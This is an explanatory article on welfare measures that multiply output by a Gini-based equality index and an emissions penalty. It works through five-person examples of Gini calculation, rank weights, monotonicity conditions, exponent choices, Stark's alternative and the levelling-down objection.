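# Social welfare functions that multiply output by Gini-based equality and an emissions penalty

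## What these welfare measures are and how to compute one

In welfare economics, a social welfare function is a rule that gives each possible state of a society a number, so that anyone who accepts the rule can rank the states from worse to better. One family of these functions multiplies an economy's total income by an index of how equally people share that income, and lowers the result as pollution rises.

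The economists Abram Bergson, in 1938, and Paul Samuelson, in 1947, gave social welfare functions their standard form, W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)). Here x is a state of society, U₁(x) is how well off the first person is in that state, and W turns the n individual figures into one score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, Bergson and Samuelson wanted judgments that were complete, covering every pair of states, and consistent, with no contradictions among them. The income-and-equality measures use incomes and emissions in place of each person's well-being, which makes them easy to compute from ordinary statistics but also opens them to a good deal of criticism.

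Economists usually use these scores only to rank states. A state that scores 80 is better than one that scores 40, but not necessarily twice as good. The formula can therefore use either total or average income as long as the population stays the same size, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

### Why total income is not enough

Output, written Y, means the total income of everyone in the economy. At this level of detail, output and income are the same total, because whatever an economy produces and sells becomes somebody's income. The usual measure for a country is gross domestic product (GDP). Simon Kuznets, one of the architects of national income accounting, warned decades ago that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income" (quoted in the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts*,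 2026).

Theory supports the warning. A rise in national income does show a rise in welfare under certain assumptions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as stringent. The most conspicuous is that the distribution of income is already socially optimal, which few people would grant about any real country. Nora Lustig, who co-chaired the UN group, says in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026) that GDP leaves out inequality, poverty and environmental degradation. One example the group gives is Eastern Africa, where median GDP per head rose from 509 to 846 dollars a year while the region continued to lose biodiversity.

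A government could publish figures for income, equality and pollution side by side instead of combining them into one number. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP recommended something close to that, with 31 indicators. But its members conceded that when one indicator improves and another gets worse, readers cannot tell from such a list whether the country is better off overall. A single score gives an answer, but somebody has to decide how much inequality counts against income. The group did not reach consensus on a headline number of its own.

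### Computing the Gini coefficient

Take an economy of five people with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. Output is 200 and the average income is 40.

The Gini coefficient, G, measures income inequality. It is 0 when all incomes are equal and nears 1 when one person has all the income. Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) explains it through two strangers who meet in the street and compare incomes. G is the expected gap between their incomes divided by twice the average income. Dividing by average income matters because gaps in a rich country are large in money terms even when they are modest relative to what people earn.

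To get the expected gap, the handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* recommends a square table with a cell for every possible pair of incomes. For the five people it looks like this:

| | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| **20** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| **30** | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| **40** | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
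| **100** | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 0 |

The entries in the 25 cells add up to 800, so the average gap is 32. Dividing 32 by 80, which is twice the average income, gives G = 0.4.

The Lorenz curve gives a second way to compute G and check the result. It plots the share of all income that goes to the poorest fifth of people, the poorest two fifths and so on. Here the shares are 5, 15, 30, 50 and 100 percent. If incomes were equal, the curve would be a straight diagonal. G is the area between that diagonal and the actual curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. For the five people, this is 0.2 divided by 0.5, which is again 0.4.

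CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Measuring economic inequality* gives a Gini coefficient of 0.40 for market income in the Netherlands in 2020, the same as in the five-person economy. For disposable income, which is what households have after taxes and cash benefits, the Dutch figure was 0.31. With output held fixed, using the Gini for disposable income instead of market income raises income times one minus G by 15 percent.

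### The equality index and its two versions

The equality index, E, is one minus the Gini coefficient. For the five people the plain version is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

The square table pairs each person with himself, and those diagonal cells are always zero. They lower the average gap, so the plain Gini coefficient can never reach 1. Its maximum for N people is (N−1)/N, which is well below 1 in small populations. Stark (2024), in *A Note on Sen's Representation of the Gini Coefficient*, gives the example of five farmers, one of whom has the entire crop while the other four have nothing. The plain formula yields 4/5, even though this is the most unequal division possible.

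Multiplying G by N/(N−1) corrects this, and is the same as averaging over pairs of different people only. Stark defends the correction using Amartya Sen's description of the Gini coefficient as a total of the "depression" people feel on seeing that someone else earns more. The top earner has nobody above him, so only N−1 people contribute to the total, and Stark argues that N−1 is therefore the right number to divide by. Even without accepting this psychology, one can want the correction because it lets the index cover the full range from 0 to 1.

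With five people, the correction turns 0.4 into 0.5, and the normalised equality index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The two versions agree to several decimal places for a country of millions, but not in textbook examples and simulations. CORE Econ uses the corrected version without mentioning the correction and finds a Gini coefficient of 0.56 for three people with incomes of 2, 4 and 12, where the square-table recipe gives 0.37. The difference is greatest when one person has everything. If one of the five people had all 200 units, income times the plain index would still be 40, while income times the normalised index would be zero, however large output was.

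Multiplying income by equality gives what economists call the equally distributed equivalent, the total income that, if shared evenly, would be exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution. In the five-person economy, Y × E is 200 × 0.5 = 100. An economy in which everybody had 20 would also score 100, since its output is 100 and its equality index is 1. Anyone who adopts the normalised measure therefore accepts that these five people could lose half their combined income without any loss of welfare, if the loss brought complete equality. With the plain index, they could lose 40 percent. Either figure is a strong ethical commitment that is easy to overlook in so short a formula.

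### Adding emissions

An emissions penalty is a factor, or in some measures a subtraction, that lowers measured welfare as emissions rise. The version in the three-factor product comes from cap-and-trade markets, in which a government issues a limited number of allowances, each covering a unit of emissions. Firms can trade allowances, and a firm that emits more than its allowances cover pays a fine. Excess emissions, written e, are emissions above the allowances issued. If the government issues allowances for 90 units and firms emit 100, e = 10. If it issues allowances for 100 units and firms still emit 100, e = 0, even though emissions are the same.

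The whole measure is then

W = Y × E × exp(−c × e)

where exp is the exponential function (2.718… raised to the power in the brackets) and c is a number that sets the severity of the penalty. When there are no excess emissions the last factor is 1 and nothing happens to the score. As e grows the factor shrinks towards zero without ever getting there. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon Market Simulation with Adaptive Mechanism Design*, gave exactly this product to a simulated government as its goal, with the normalised equality index in the middle. They call the first factor "productivity", but it is the sum of the coins that the simulated firms hold, so it corresponds to output and not to output per hour.

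For the five people, let e = 10 and c = 0.02. The value of c is chosen rather than measured. At 0.02, each further unit of excess emissions lowers the score by about 2 percent.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output, Y | 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 100 | 200 |
| Gini coefficient, G | 32 ÷ (2 × 40) | 0.4 |
| One minus G | 1 − 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Normalised equality index, E | 1 − (0.4 × 5/4) | 0.5 |
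| Penalty factor | exp(−0.02 × 10) | 0.819 |
| Three-factor product, W | 200 × 0.5 × 0.819 | 81.9 |

Corrado Gini published his coefficient in 1912. Eytan Sheshinski, and a few years later Sen (1976) in *Real National Income*, multiplied income by equality to measure welfare. Environmental corrections, including those in national development indices, came later. The formula that multiplies all three factors dates from the 2024 carbon-market study.

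### Three conditions on a welfare measure

Economists judge formulas like this one partly by whether they respect certain general conditions. Three of them matter most for the product.

The transfer principle is the requirement that moving income from a richer to a poorer person, without reversing their order, does not lower welfare. Suppose 10 units go from the person with 100 to the person with 10. Incomes become 20, 20, 30, 40 and 90, output is still 200, the normalised equality index rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and W rises from 81.9 to 98.2. (By coincidence, replacing the normalised index with the plain one would have raised the original score by the same amount, with no transfer at all.)

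Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, introduced the principle as a test for statistics of inequality. He observed that a transfer does most good when it equals half the gap between the two people, because it then makes them equal. Some common statistics fail his test. The mean deviation, which is the average distance of incomes from the average income, does not change when 5 units pass from the person with 30 to the person with 10, since both are below the average before and after. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0.38, and Dalton found that Gini's approach registers every such transfer. He also noted that the principle applies only when total income and the number of people stay the same. When output changes too, a welfare measure needs some further basis for its ranking.

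Under the Pareto principle, a change that makes everyone better off by their own judgment is an improvement. Suppose each of the five people would gladly give up one unit of income to be rid of a noisy road. The quieter, slightly poorer state is then better under the Pareto principle. But the three-factor product does not include noise, so the loss of income lowers it from 81.9 to 77.8.

A welfare measure is monotonic if it rises whenever someone's income rises and nobody's falls. Monotonicity resembles the Pareto principle but concerns only incomes, not what people think of them. If the richest of five people goes from 100 to 110 and the other four incomes stay the same, a monotonic measure must rise. This case is difficult for a measure that includes an equality index, because both output and the gap between the richest person and everyone else have grown. Whether the measure rises depends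 on how much weight it gives to the richest person's income.

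## How income times equality weights each person's income

When the income of the richest of the five people rises from 100 to 110, income times the plain equality index rises from 120 to 122, but income times the normalised index stays at 100. This happens because multiplying income by equality gives a weighted sum of everyone's incomes, in which each person's weight depends only on their place in the income order.

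### Deriving the weights

The derivation uses only the square table of pairs, in which each cell holds the larger of two incomes minus the smaller. People are numbered from 1 (the poorest) to N (the richest), and xᵢ is the income of person i. xᵢ enters with a plus sign when person i is paired with the i − 1 people below him, and with a minus sign when he is paired with the N − i people above him. Over these pairs, xᵢ counts a net (i − 1) − (N − i) = 2i − N − 1 times.

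For five people, these multipliers are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Multiplying incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 by them and adding the results gives −40 − 40 + 0 + 80 + 400 = 400. Every pair appears twice in the table, so the cells add up to 800, as before.

Dividing the total of the cells by N² and by twice the average income, as in the earlier calculation, gives

G = Σ (2i − N − 1)xᵢ ÷ (N × Y)

where Σ means the sum over all N people. Amiel and Cowell (1997), in *Inequality, Welfare and Monotonicity*, use this form of the Gini coefficient, and Subramanian (2004), in *Indicators of Inequality and Poverty*, gives an equivalent one that counts ranks from the top. The last step is to multiply G by Y and subtract the result from Y:

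Y × (1 − G) = Σ [(2N − 2i + 1)/N] × xᵢ

The term in brackets is the rank weight, which is how much the measure rises when person i gains one unit of income. With the normalised Gini index, the weight is 2(N − i)/(N − 1).

| Income | Weight, plain index | Weighted income | Weight, normalised index | Weighted income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 28 | 1.5 | 30 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
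| 40 | 0.6 | 24 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 5 | **120** | 5 | **100** |

Under the normalised index, the richest person's income has zero weight. If it doubles from 100 to 200, output rises from 200 to 300, but the equality index falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so their product stays at 100. With the plain index, the product would rise from 120 to 140. In a society of two people, income times the normalised index is twice the poorer person's income.

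The two strangers who meet in the street help explain why the richest person's weight is zero under the normalised index. Suppose somebody records the lower of the two incomes at each meeting. The average of the recorded incomes is average income times one minus G, because the lower income equals the pair's average minus half the gap between them. For the five people, it is 24 if a person can meet himself and 20 if he can't. Multiplying these figures by five gives 120 and 100. A person's weight therefore reflects how often his income is recorded. The richest person's income is recorded only when he meets himself, and normalising the index removes those meetings.

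The two weights for any person never differ by more than 1/N, so the difference disappears in large populations. In a country of ten million, the plain index gives the richest person a weight of one ten-millionth, so a gain of ten million dollars for that person counts as one dollar. Everyone else's weight is close to 2 × (1 − p), where p is the share of the population that is poorer. It is 1.8 at the tenth percentile, 1 at the median, 0.2 at the ninetieth percentile and 0.02 at the ninety-ninth. An extra 100 billion dollars split equally among the top tenth of earners raises the measure by about 10 billion, compared with about 190 billion if the bottom tenth receives it.

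The zero weight is therefore not limited to small examples, but it matters more in simulations, where one agent can hold a large share of all income. Wang and colleagues used the normalised index in their carbon-market study, so the richest firm's coins added nothing to the simulated government's score. The emissions penalty multiplies all the weights by the same number, which leaves their proportions unchanged.

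The weights also change when people change places. If the person with 10 receives 50 more, he overtakes three others. His first ten extra units count 1.8 each, the next ten 1.4, the next ten 1 and the last twenty 0.6, for a total gain of 54 under the plain index. A person's weight can also change while his own income stays the same. The person with 30 has a weight of 1 because two people are above him and two below. If the upper two fell to 25 each, he would be the richest of the five, and his weight would drop to 0.2.

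A utilitarian sum in which each person's utility depends only on their own income cannot reproduce the rank weights. In such a sum, one more unit of income for someone with 30 adds the same amount whatever others earn. The product therefore needs some other justification.

### Where the rank weights came from

Amiel and Cowell list six attempts between 1970 and 1985 to work out what view of social welfare, if any, underlies the Gini coefficient. One of the first was Sheshinski (1972), *Relation between a social welfare function and the gini index*, a comment in the *Journal of Economic Theory*. As Amiel and Cowell report it, Sheshinski's function was n²(1 − G)μ, where n is the number of people and μ their average income. Because n²μ is Y multiplied by n, the function ranks societies just as Y × (1 − G) does when population is fixed, but may not when population changes. If two identical countries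 merged, the new country would score four times as much as either had before.

Sen gave a fuller argument in 1976. *Beyond GDP*, Fleurbaey's 2008 survey of welfare measurement, explains it as an extension of what economists infer about a single shopper. If the shopper likes mixed baskets of goods at least as much as lopsided ones, then for any basket there is a set of prices at which every cheaper basket is worse for him. These prices express how much he values a little more of each good, given what he already has, and may differ from the prices in shops.

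The next step is to treat everything a society consumes as one large basket in which bread for Anna and bread for Ben are different goods, each with its own price. If Anna and Ben buy at the same market prices, bread costs the same relative to shoes for both of them, so each person's prices in the basket are the market prices multiplied by a single weight for that person. The value of the basket is then a weighted sum of what people spend. Anyone averse to inequality will give larger weights to those who spend less, but the argument so far doesn't determine how much larger.

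Each person's weight depends on their rank. The richest person gets a weight of 1, the next richest 2, and so on up to N for the poorest, and the weights are then scaled to add up to N. Fleurbaey gives the resulting ratio of weighted to unweighted spending as 1 − G, but strictly this holds only for large populations. In the five-person economy, treating income as spending, the weights from poorest to richest are 1.67, 1.33, 1, 0.67 and 0.33, and the weighted total is 133, not the 120 that 1 − G gives. All three sets of weights start from the number of people who are richer than a given person. Sen's ranks add one to that number, the plain index adds a half, and the normalised index adds nothing. Sen also used ranks to build a poverty index, and Subramanian notes that the Gini coefficient appears there too, as an approximation when the number of poor people is large.

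The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (1998) on Sen's Nobel prize mentions average income times one minus G as a measure that he derived from axioms. That is correct, but the result depends mostly on the axiom about ranks. The squares of the ranks (25, 16, 9, 4 and 1 for the five people, scaled in the same way) would fit the rest of the argument equally well and would give a total of 100. Evenly spaced weights are easy to explain and lead to a statistic that governments already publish, but the theory of the shopper gives no reason to accept them to someone who thinks they count the incomes of the rich too much or too little.

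The product form also adds little support, because people who disagree about how much the poor should count can all express their views as income times equality. Fleurbaey points out that one can write any welfare function that rises with every income as the product of average income and a second factor, the equally distributed equivalent divided by total income. The handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calls average income times one minus G the "Sen welfare function", but it writes the geometric mean in the same way, with an inequality index by the economist Anthony Atkinson in place of G.

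For the same reason, either factor alone can mislead. If the richest person's income doubles in the five-person economy, a government could report 50 percent growth with some loss of equality, even though the normalised product hasn't changed. Fleurbaey remarks that people can usually describe a catastrophe as an even greater catastrophe combined with some good event. He considers a decomposition useful when readers see all of its terms.

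Ben Porath and Gilboa (1994), in *Linear measures, the gini index, and the income-equality trade-off*, took a different route. They began with a policymaker who compares only distributions of the same total income, and gave axioms under which the policymaker's measure of inequality is linear. Extended to distributions with different totals, these axioms lead to an evaluation that is linear as well. In the case of the Gini index it is a linear combination of total income and the index. If inequality is expressed in money, as Y × G, such a combination has the form

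W = Y − λ × (Y × G)

where λ is the strength of the concern about inequality. The product Y × (1 − G) is the case in which λ equals 1. That is a round number, but a linear combination as such is compatible with 0.5 or 1.2.

### What the argument from ranks leaves out

Sen's argument also only ranks situations, and it can give conflicting rankings when it compares countries. According to Fleurbaey, Sen divided each population into the same number of equal groups, ordered by income, and asked whether the people of country A were better off than they would have been with country B's distribution of consumption. The answer can be yes for A at A's prices and yes for B at B's prices. Suppose the typical person in A consumes four units of rice and one of fish, and the typical person in B consumes one of rice and four of fish. Rice costs twice as much as fish in A and half as much in B. At A's prices,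 A's basket is worth 9 and B's is worth 6. At B's prices, A's is worth 6 and B's is worth 9. Multiplying each country's GDP by one minus its Gini coefficient always yields a single ranking, which hides this ambiguity.

Peter Hammond raised a more basic objection in 1978, which Fleurbaey reports in a footnote. Hammond proved that rank weights are compatible with a welfare function that respects the Pareto principle only if everyone's Engel curves are linear and identical. An Engel curve shows how a person's spending on a good changes with income, so the rich and the poor would have to divide each additional dollar among food, housing, travel and everything else in the same way.

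When poor families spend more of an additional dollar on food than rich families do, a rise in food prices changes the value of money more for the poor. Weights based only on income rank don't reflect this difference. Fleurbaey concludes that rank weights "are, however, very special and cannot be used in general". The objection doesn't apply to an economy with only one good, where everyone has the same straight-line Engel curve. A simulation in which agents only collect coins comes close to this. National statistics describe economies with many goods, so for them the product of income and equality is best understood as a judgment about incomes, which may not agree with people's own judgments of their lives.

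### When a gain at the top lowers the score

A measure that puts more emphasis on inequality than the product does may fall when the richest person gains. With the linear form Y − λ × (Y × G), the weight on the richest person is 1 − λ(N − 1)/N. This weight reaches zero when λ is N/(N − 1), the factor that normalises the Gini coefficient. Within this family, the normalised index therefore puts the most emphasis on inequality possible without counting a gain to the richest person as a loss. For five people, the limit on λ is 1.25, and at λ = 2 the richest person's weight would be −0.6.

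Amiel and Cowell found a condition that covers any measure calculated from average income and the Gini coefficient. The hardest case is growth that goes entirely to the richest person, because no other way of distributing the same growth raises G as much. In a large population, a small rise in average income of this kind lowers 1 − G in the same proportion: 1 percent more income comes with 1 percent less equality. A monotonic measure has to rise all the same. Writing H for the measure and μ for average income, they require

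−H_μ / H_G > (1 − G)/μ

where H_μ is the change in the measure per unit of average income and H_G, a negative number, is its change per unit of G. The left-hand side is the rise in G that would cancel the benefit of one more unit of average income. The right-hand side is the rise in G that actually occurs when all the growth goes to the top. Amiel and Cowell also express the condition as an elasticity below one, which amounts to requiring that a rise of less than 1 percent in average income can make up for a 1 percent fall in the equality index. Their proof doesn't depend on calculus. This is an advantage because measures based on the Gini coefficient have kinks at the points where two people have equal incomes and are about to change places.

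They applied the condition to four published functions: Sheshinski's, one by Katz, one by Kakwani, and one that Chipman and Dagum each proposed. The table shows what the condition implies for a large country with a Gini coefficient of 0.4. If average income rises by 1 percent and the richest person gets the whole increase, G rises by 0.006.

| Measure | Proposed by | Rise in G that cancels 1 percent more average income |
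|---|---|---|
| μ/(1 + G) | Kakwani | 0.014 |
| log μ − G | Katz | 0.010 |
| μ(1 − G) | Sheshinski, apart from the factor n² | 0.006 |
| μ(1 − G)/(1 + G) | Chipman and Dagum | 0.004 |

The first two functions are monotonic because they would still rise even if G increased by more than it ever does when someone's income grows. The product of income and equality, which is Sheshinski's function, is a borderline case. Amiel and Cowell count it as monotonic, and with the plain Gini it is for any finite population, because the richest person's income still has a small weight of 1/N. With the normalised Gini, the product isn't strictly monotonic, because it stays level when the richest person gains, but it never falls when someone's income rises.

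The Chipman–Dagum function does fall. Amiel and Cowell show this with two societies of three people.

| | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Richest person's income | 4,500 | 4,600 |
| Middle income | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Poorest person's income | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Average income | 4,000 | 4,033 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.056 | 0.061 |
| Chipman–Dagum function | 3,579 | 3,572 |
| Average income × plain equality index | 3,778 | 3,789 |
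| Average income × normalised equality index | 3,667 | 3,667 |

Societies A and B differ only in that the richest person has 100 more in B. Nobody is poorer in B, yet the Chipman–Dagum function ranks it below A. The last two rows extend Amiel and Cowell's example by applying the product to the same incomes. The product rises slightly from A to B with the plain index and does not change with the normalised one.

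The formula μ(1 − G)/(1 + G) can penalise a raise that looks harmless. Few people would guess this from the formula, which is a good reason to check such formulas before using them. It is less clear whether the penalty is a defect. Amiel and Cowell acknowledge that not everyone accepts monotonicity as a welfare principle, and Stark (2025), in *On a Transformation of the Gini Coefficient*, objects to Sen's measure because it increases with every rise in the top income. But someone who wants gains at the top to count as losses should choose that openly and be able to say at what point this starts.

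### Raising the equality index to a power

A planner who thinks that the product treats equality too lightly has a simple remedy, which is to raise the equality index to a power:

W = Y × (1 − G)ᵏ

The measure is output alone when k = 0 and output times equality when k = 1. The larger k is, the more inequality lowers the measure.

Some ways of multiplying efficiency by equity leave no choice of exponents. Graaff (1977), in *Equity and Efficiency as Components of the General Welfare*, defined both factors in terms of what an economy could produce. As Fleurbaey describes it, efficiency is the smallest fraction of any producible bundle of goods that would keep everyone as satisfied as they are now. Welfare is the smallest fraction that would keep social welfare at its present level. Equity is defined as welfare divided by efficiency, so welfare equals efficiency times equity, each with an exponent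 of one. For example, if 90 percent would keep everyone as satisfied and 60 percent, distributed better, would maintain social welfare, then equity is 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67.

One minus the Gini coefficient has no such anchor. Its square and its square root rank societies with the same output in the same order as the index itself does, so we can't choose between them by comparing inequality alone. The choice matters when output differs. Amiel and Cowell end by warning that economists sometimes regard the scale of an inequality measure as irrelevant, even though it affects the trade-off between equity and efficiency.

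In a large population, any k above 1 fails their condition. If a 1 percent rise in average income goes entirely to the very top, G rises by 0.01(1 − G), but a rise of 0.01(1 − G)/k is enough to cancel the income gain. With the plain index, k can be somewhat above 1 in a small population without failing. In the five-person economy, the richest person's gains lower the score only when k exceeds 1.5.

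To see who else is affected, write S for the rank-weighted sum Y × (1 − G). Then Y × (1 − G)ᵏ is the same as Sᵏ ÷ Yᵏ⁻¹. One more unit for person i raises S by that person's rank weight, wᵢ, and raises Y by 1. The numerator grows in the proportion k × wᵢ/S and the denominator in the proportion (k − 1)/Y. Since S/Y is 1 − G, the score falls whenever

wᵢ < (1 − G) × (k − 1)/k

For the five people and the plain index, one more unit of income changes the score as follows.

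| Who gains one unit | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with 10 | 1.55 | 1.8 | 1.80 |
| Person with 20 | 1.29 | 1.4 | 1.32 |
| Person with 30 | 1.03 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Person with 40 | 0.77 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Person with 100 | 0.52 | 0.2 | −0.12 |

With an exponent of one half on equality, a gain to anyone raises the score, but the poor get less priority. A unit of income for the poorest person counts three times as much as one for the richest, compared with nine times under the simple product. With an exponent of 2, gains to the richest person lower the score. If that person's income rises from 100 to 110, the score falls from 72 to 70.9.

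In a large country, the penalty applies to many people, not just one. The rank weight is about 2 × (1 − p), so the score falls when anyone in the top (1 − G)(k − 1)/(2k) of the population gains income. With a Gini coefficient of 0.4 and k = 2, that is the top 15 percent, which could easily include a senior nurse or an engineer. The group is larger in more equal countries, reaching 20 percent at a Gini coefficient of 0.2. This runs against the usual reason for choosing a high exponent, which is to be strict where inequality is severe.

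With the normalised index, the richest person's income raises Y but doesn't affect S. Any exponent above 1 on equality therefore makes that person's gains count as a loss, even in small populations.

A government that maximised such a score would also have a reason to destroy income. In the five-person example, with the plain index and k = 2, destroying 60 of the richest person's 100 units would reduce output from 200 to 140 but raise the score from 72 to 83.3. Under the simple product with the plain index, the same act would lower the score from 120 to 108. With the normalised index and no exponent, the score would stay at 100, so the government would be indifferent.

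## Objections to the Gini coefficient as the measure of equality

Someone who thinks income times equality penalises gains at the top too little could raise the equality index to a power. Stark (2025) proposes another remedy, because he finds it "worrisome" that any increase in the top income raises Sen's measure. That measure includes the Gini coefficient to penalise inequality, and a gain at the very top increases inequality more than any other gain of the same size. Stark and Budzinski (2021) had already described the problem, without solving it, in *A social‐psychological reconstruction of Amartya Sen's measures of inequality and social welfare*.

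For two people with incomes y₁ and y₂, where y₁ is the lower, Stark's function is

W = (1 − α) × (y₁ + y₂) − α × ½(y₂ − y₁)

The last term contains what Stark calls income-based stress, the gap between the two people's incomes divided by the number of people. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much stress counts against income. One more unit of income for the poorer person raises W by 1 − α/2, which is always positive. One more unit for the richer person changes W by 1 − 3α/2, which is negative when α exceeds 2/3. With α = 0.8 and incomes of 10 and 20, W is 2, and it falls to 0 if the richer person's income rises to 30.

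This function is closer to Sen's than Stark suggests. Total stress equals output times the plain Gini coefficient, so W belongs to the linear family Y − λ × (Y × G), with λ equal to α/(1 − α). At α = ½ it ranks societies exactly as Sen's measure, output times the plain equality index, does. The critical weight for N people is N/(2N − 1), which is 2/3 for two people, 5/9 for five and barely above ½ for a country. Sen's measure is therefore a borderline case for a country.

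For larger populations Stark uses logarithms:

W = (1 − β) × log(total income) − β × log(total stress)

This version is harder to defend. With β = ½, it ranks societies by the Gini coefficient alone. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) points out that minimising the coefficient generally doesn't lead to a Pareto-optimal result, so some people could be made better off without making anyone worse off. As incomes converge, total stress approaches zero and W grows without limit. Five people with nearly equal incomes of about 1 can therefore outscore any unequal society, however rich.

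Another oddity is that the critical weight on stress rises with inequality in a two-person society. It is ½(1 − y₁/y₂), or 0.25 when the incomes are 10 and 20 and 0.45 when they are 10 and 100. At β = 0.3, a gain for the richer person therefore lowers W in the first society but raises it in the second. Stark's explanation is that a richer society has more room for gains at the top. But the critical weight depends only on the ratio of the two incomes, so halving the poorer person's income raises it as much as doubling the richer person's.

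One objection to Stark is that any weight above the critical one violates monotonicity and, like a high exponent, lets a government raise measured welfare by destroying some of the richest person's income. Stark can answer that a gain at the top does hurt somebody, because people with less feel worse when they see it. Surveys could test this psychological claim. He suggests asking people how much the poorer person's income would have to rise to make up for a given rise in the richer person's. If they answered 2 for every 10, α would be 0.75 in the two-person formula. He reports no such survey, so for now α is as free a choice as the exponent k. He also thinks poor societies might care either more or less about stress than rich ones.

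### Ranks instead of income gaps

When one unit of income moves from a richer person to a poorer one, output times the plain equality index rises by 2/N for each place the unit moves down the income order, where N is the number of people. The size of the income gap makes no difference. In the five-person economy, moving one unit from the person with 100 to the person with 40 raises the product by 0.4. Moving one from the person with 40 to the person with 30 also raises it by 0.4, although the gap is only a sixth as large. Moving one from the person with 30 to the person with 10 raises it by 0.8, because another person's income falls between theirs.

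In a large country, moving a dollar from the 60th percentile to the 40th raises the measure by 0.40, while moving one from the 10th percentile to the 5th raises it by only 0.10. If the poorest tenth go hungry while everyone else gets by, the second transfer should raise it more.

In *Poverty, Inequality and Unemployment*, Sen (1973) derived the Gini ranking from four axioms, for distributions of a fixed total among people with distinct incomes. The most controversial axiom lets the weights reflect only the order in which everyone would rank the positions, so any two neighbours in that order must differ in weight by the same amount. Sen conceded that he did not "intend to lay down my life fighting" for these axioms, and he traced the difficulty to the attempt to get numerical weights from purely ordinal information. The axiom makes sense for a planner who knows only who is better off than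 whom, but a planner with income statistics also knows the size of the gaps and would have to ignore it.

### Trade-offs that depend on bystanders

A person's weight also changes when other people move up or down the income ranking, and this can reverse a choice between two policies. Suppose Maria earns 10 and Tom earns 40. A tax would take 10 from Tom, of which 6 would go to administration and 4 to Maria, leaving Maria with 14 and Tom with 30. Three other people neither pay nor receive anything. The table gives output times the plain equality index.

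| Incomes of the other three | No tax | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 25, 100 | 115.0 | 116.2 |
| 5, 6, 100 | 71.4 | 69.4 |

The tax is an improvement in the first society and a mistake in the second, even though Maria, Tom and the tax are the same in both. Two of the bystanders are poorer than Maria in the second society, so her weight is 1 instead of 1.8. The normalised index produces the same reversal.

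Economists call a measure separable if its ranking of two options never depends on people the choice doesn't affect. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*, contrasts this with a weaker condition, rank-separability, under which the incomes of these bystanders don't matter as long as their places in the income ranking stay the same. Income times equality satisfies only the weaker condition. For example, if the bystanders with 20 and 25 had 16 and 28 instead, the tax would still raise the score by 1.2.

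Newbery (1970), in *A theorem on the measurement of inequality*, proved that no sum of individual utilities can rank all distributions of a given total income as the Gini coefficient does, if each person's utility depends only on their own income and each additional unit of income adds less utility than the one before.

The example of the five people shows why. Suppose one unit moves from the person with 20 to the person with 10, and another from the person with 40 to the person with 100. The effects of the two transfers on G cancel, so G stays at 0.4. Their effects on the sum of utilities must cancel too, so the richest person's utility gain from 100 to 101 must depend only on the other four people. But the transfers also cancel if the richest person starts with 200. The utility gain from 200 to 201 must then equal the gain from 100 to 101, which contradicts the assumption that each additional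 unit adds less utility than the one before.

Newbery's theorem is an objection to the Gini coefficient only for people who want welfare to be a sum, a requirement Sen thought might be quite objectionable. But he added that the coefficient also fails a broader condition, that a mixture of two equally good distributions should be better than either. For example, the incomes 10, 20, 30, 40, 100 and 11, 19, 30, 39, 101 both give a score of 120, and so does their average.

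*Social welfare and the Gini coefficient revisited* (Lambert, 1985) extended Newbery's result but also found a way to reverse it, by letting utility depend on a person's place in the distribution or their deprivation relative to others. For example, suppose each person's well-being is their income minus the average amount by which others out-earn them, counting zero for anyone who doesn't. The person with 10 then has 10 − 30 = −20, and the other four have −2, 14, 28 and 100. These add up to 120, which is output times the plain equality index. On this view, only the person with 100 is a bystander in the tax example, since Tom's income affects how deprived the people below him feel. This is a strong assumption about psychology, and it doesn't help someone who opposes inequality because it is unfair.

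A better argument for giving up separability applies when well-being is hard to measure. Sakamoto reports a theorem that Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978. Suppose a ranking is separable, treats people alike, counts any person's gain as an improvement, and includes a minimal concern for equity. Suppose also that it stays the same when the unit and the zero point of everyone's well-being change together. It must then be either the utilitarian total or leximin, a rule under which the worst-off people decide the comparison and the next worst-off matter only in a tie. Rank weights avoid the extremes of ignoring distribution, as the total does, and ignoring almost everything else, as leximin does. Incomes, however, have a meaningful zero point, so one can drop the requirement about changing it and keep separability.

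### Levelling down

The philosopher Derek Parfit's levelling-down objection is about why anyone should want equality, and would apply even to a perfect measure of equality. Suppose a fire halves the income of the richest of the five people and nobody gains. The table shows how this fire, and a larger disaster that leaves everyone with 10, would affect four versions of the measure.

| Measure | Before | Richest falls to 50 | Everyone falls to 10 |
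|---|---|---|---|
| Output × plain index | 120 | 110 | 50 |
| Output × normalised index | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Output × plain index squared | 72 | 80.7 | 50 |
| Output × plain index cubed | 43.2 | 59.2 | 50 |

The objection is strongest against high exponents, because they can raise the welfare score when people at the top lose income. With the cube, the score rises even after the larger disaster, although four people lose at least half of their income and the poorest gains nothing.

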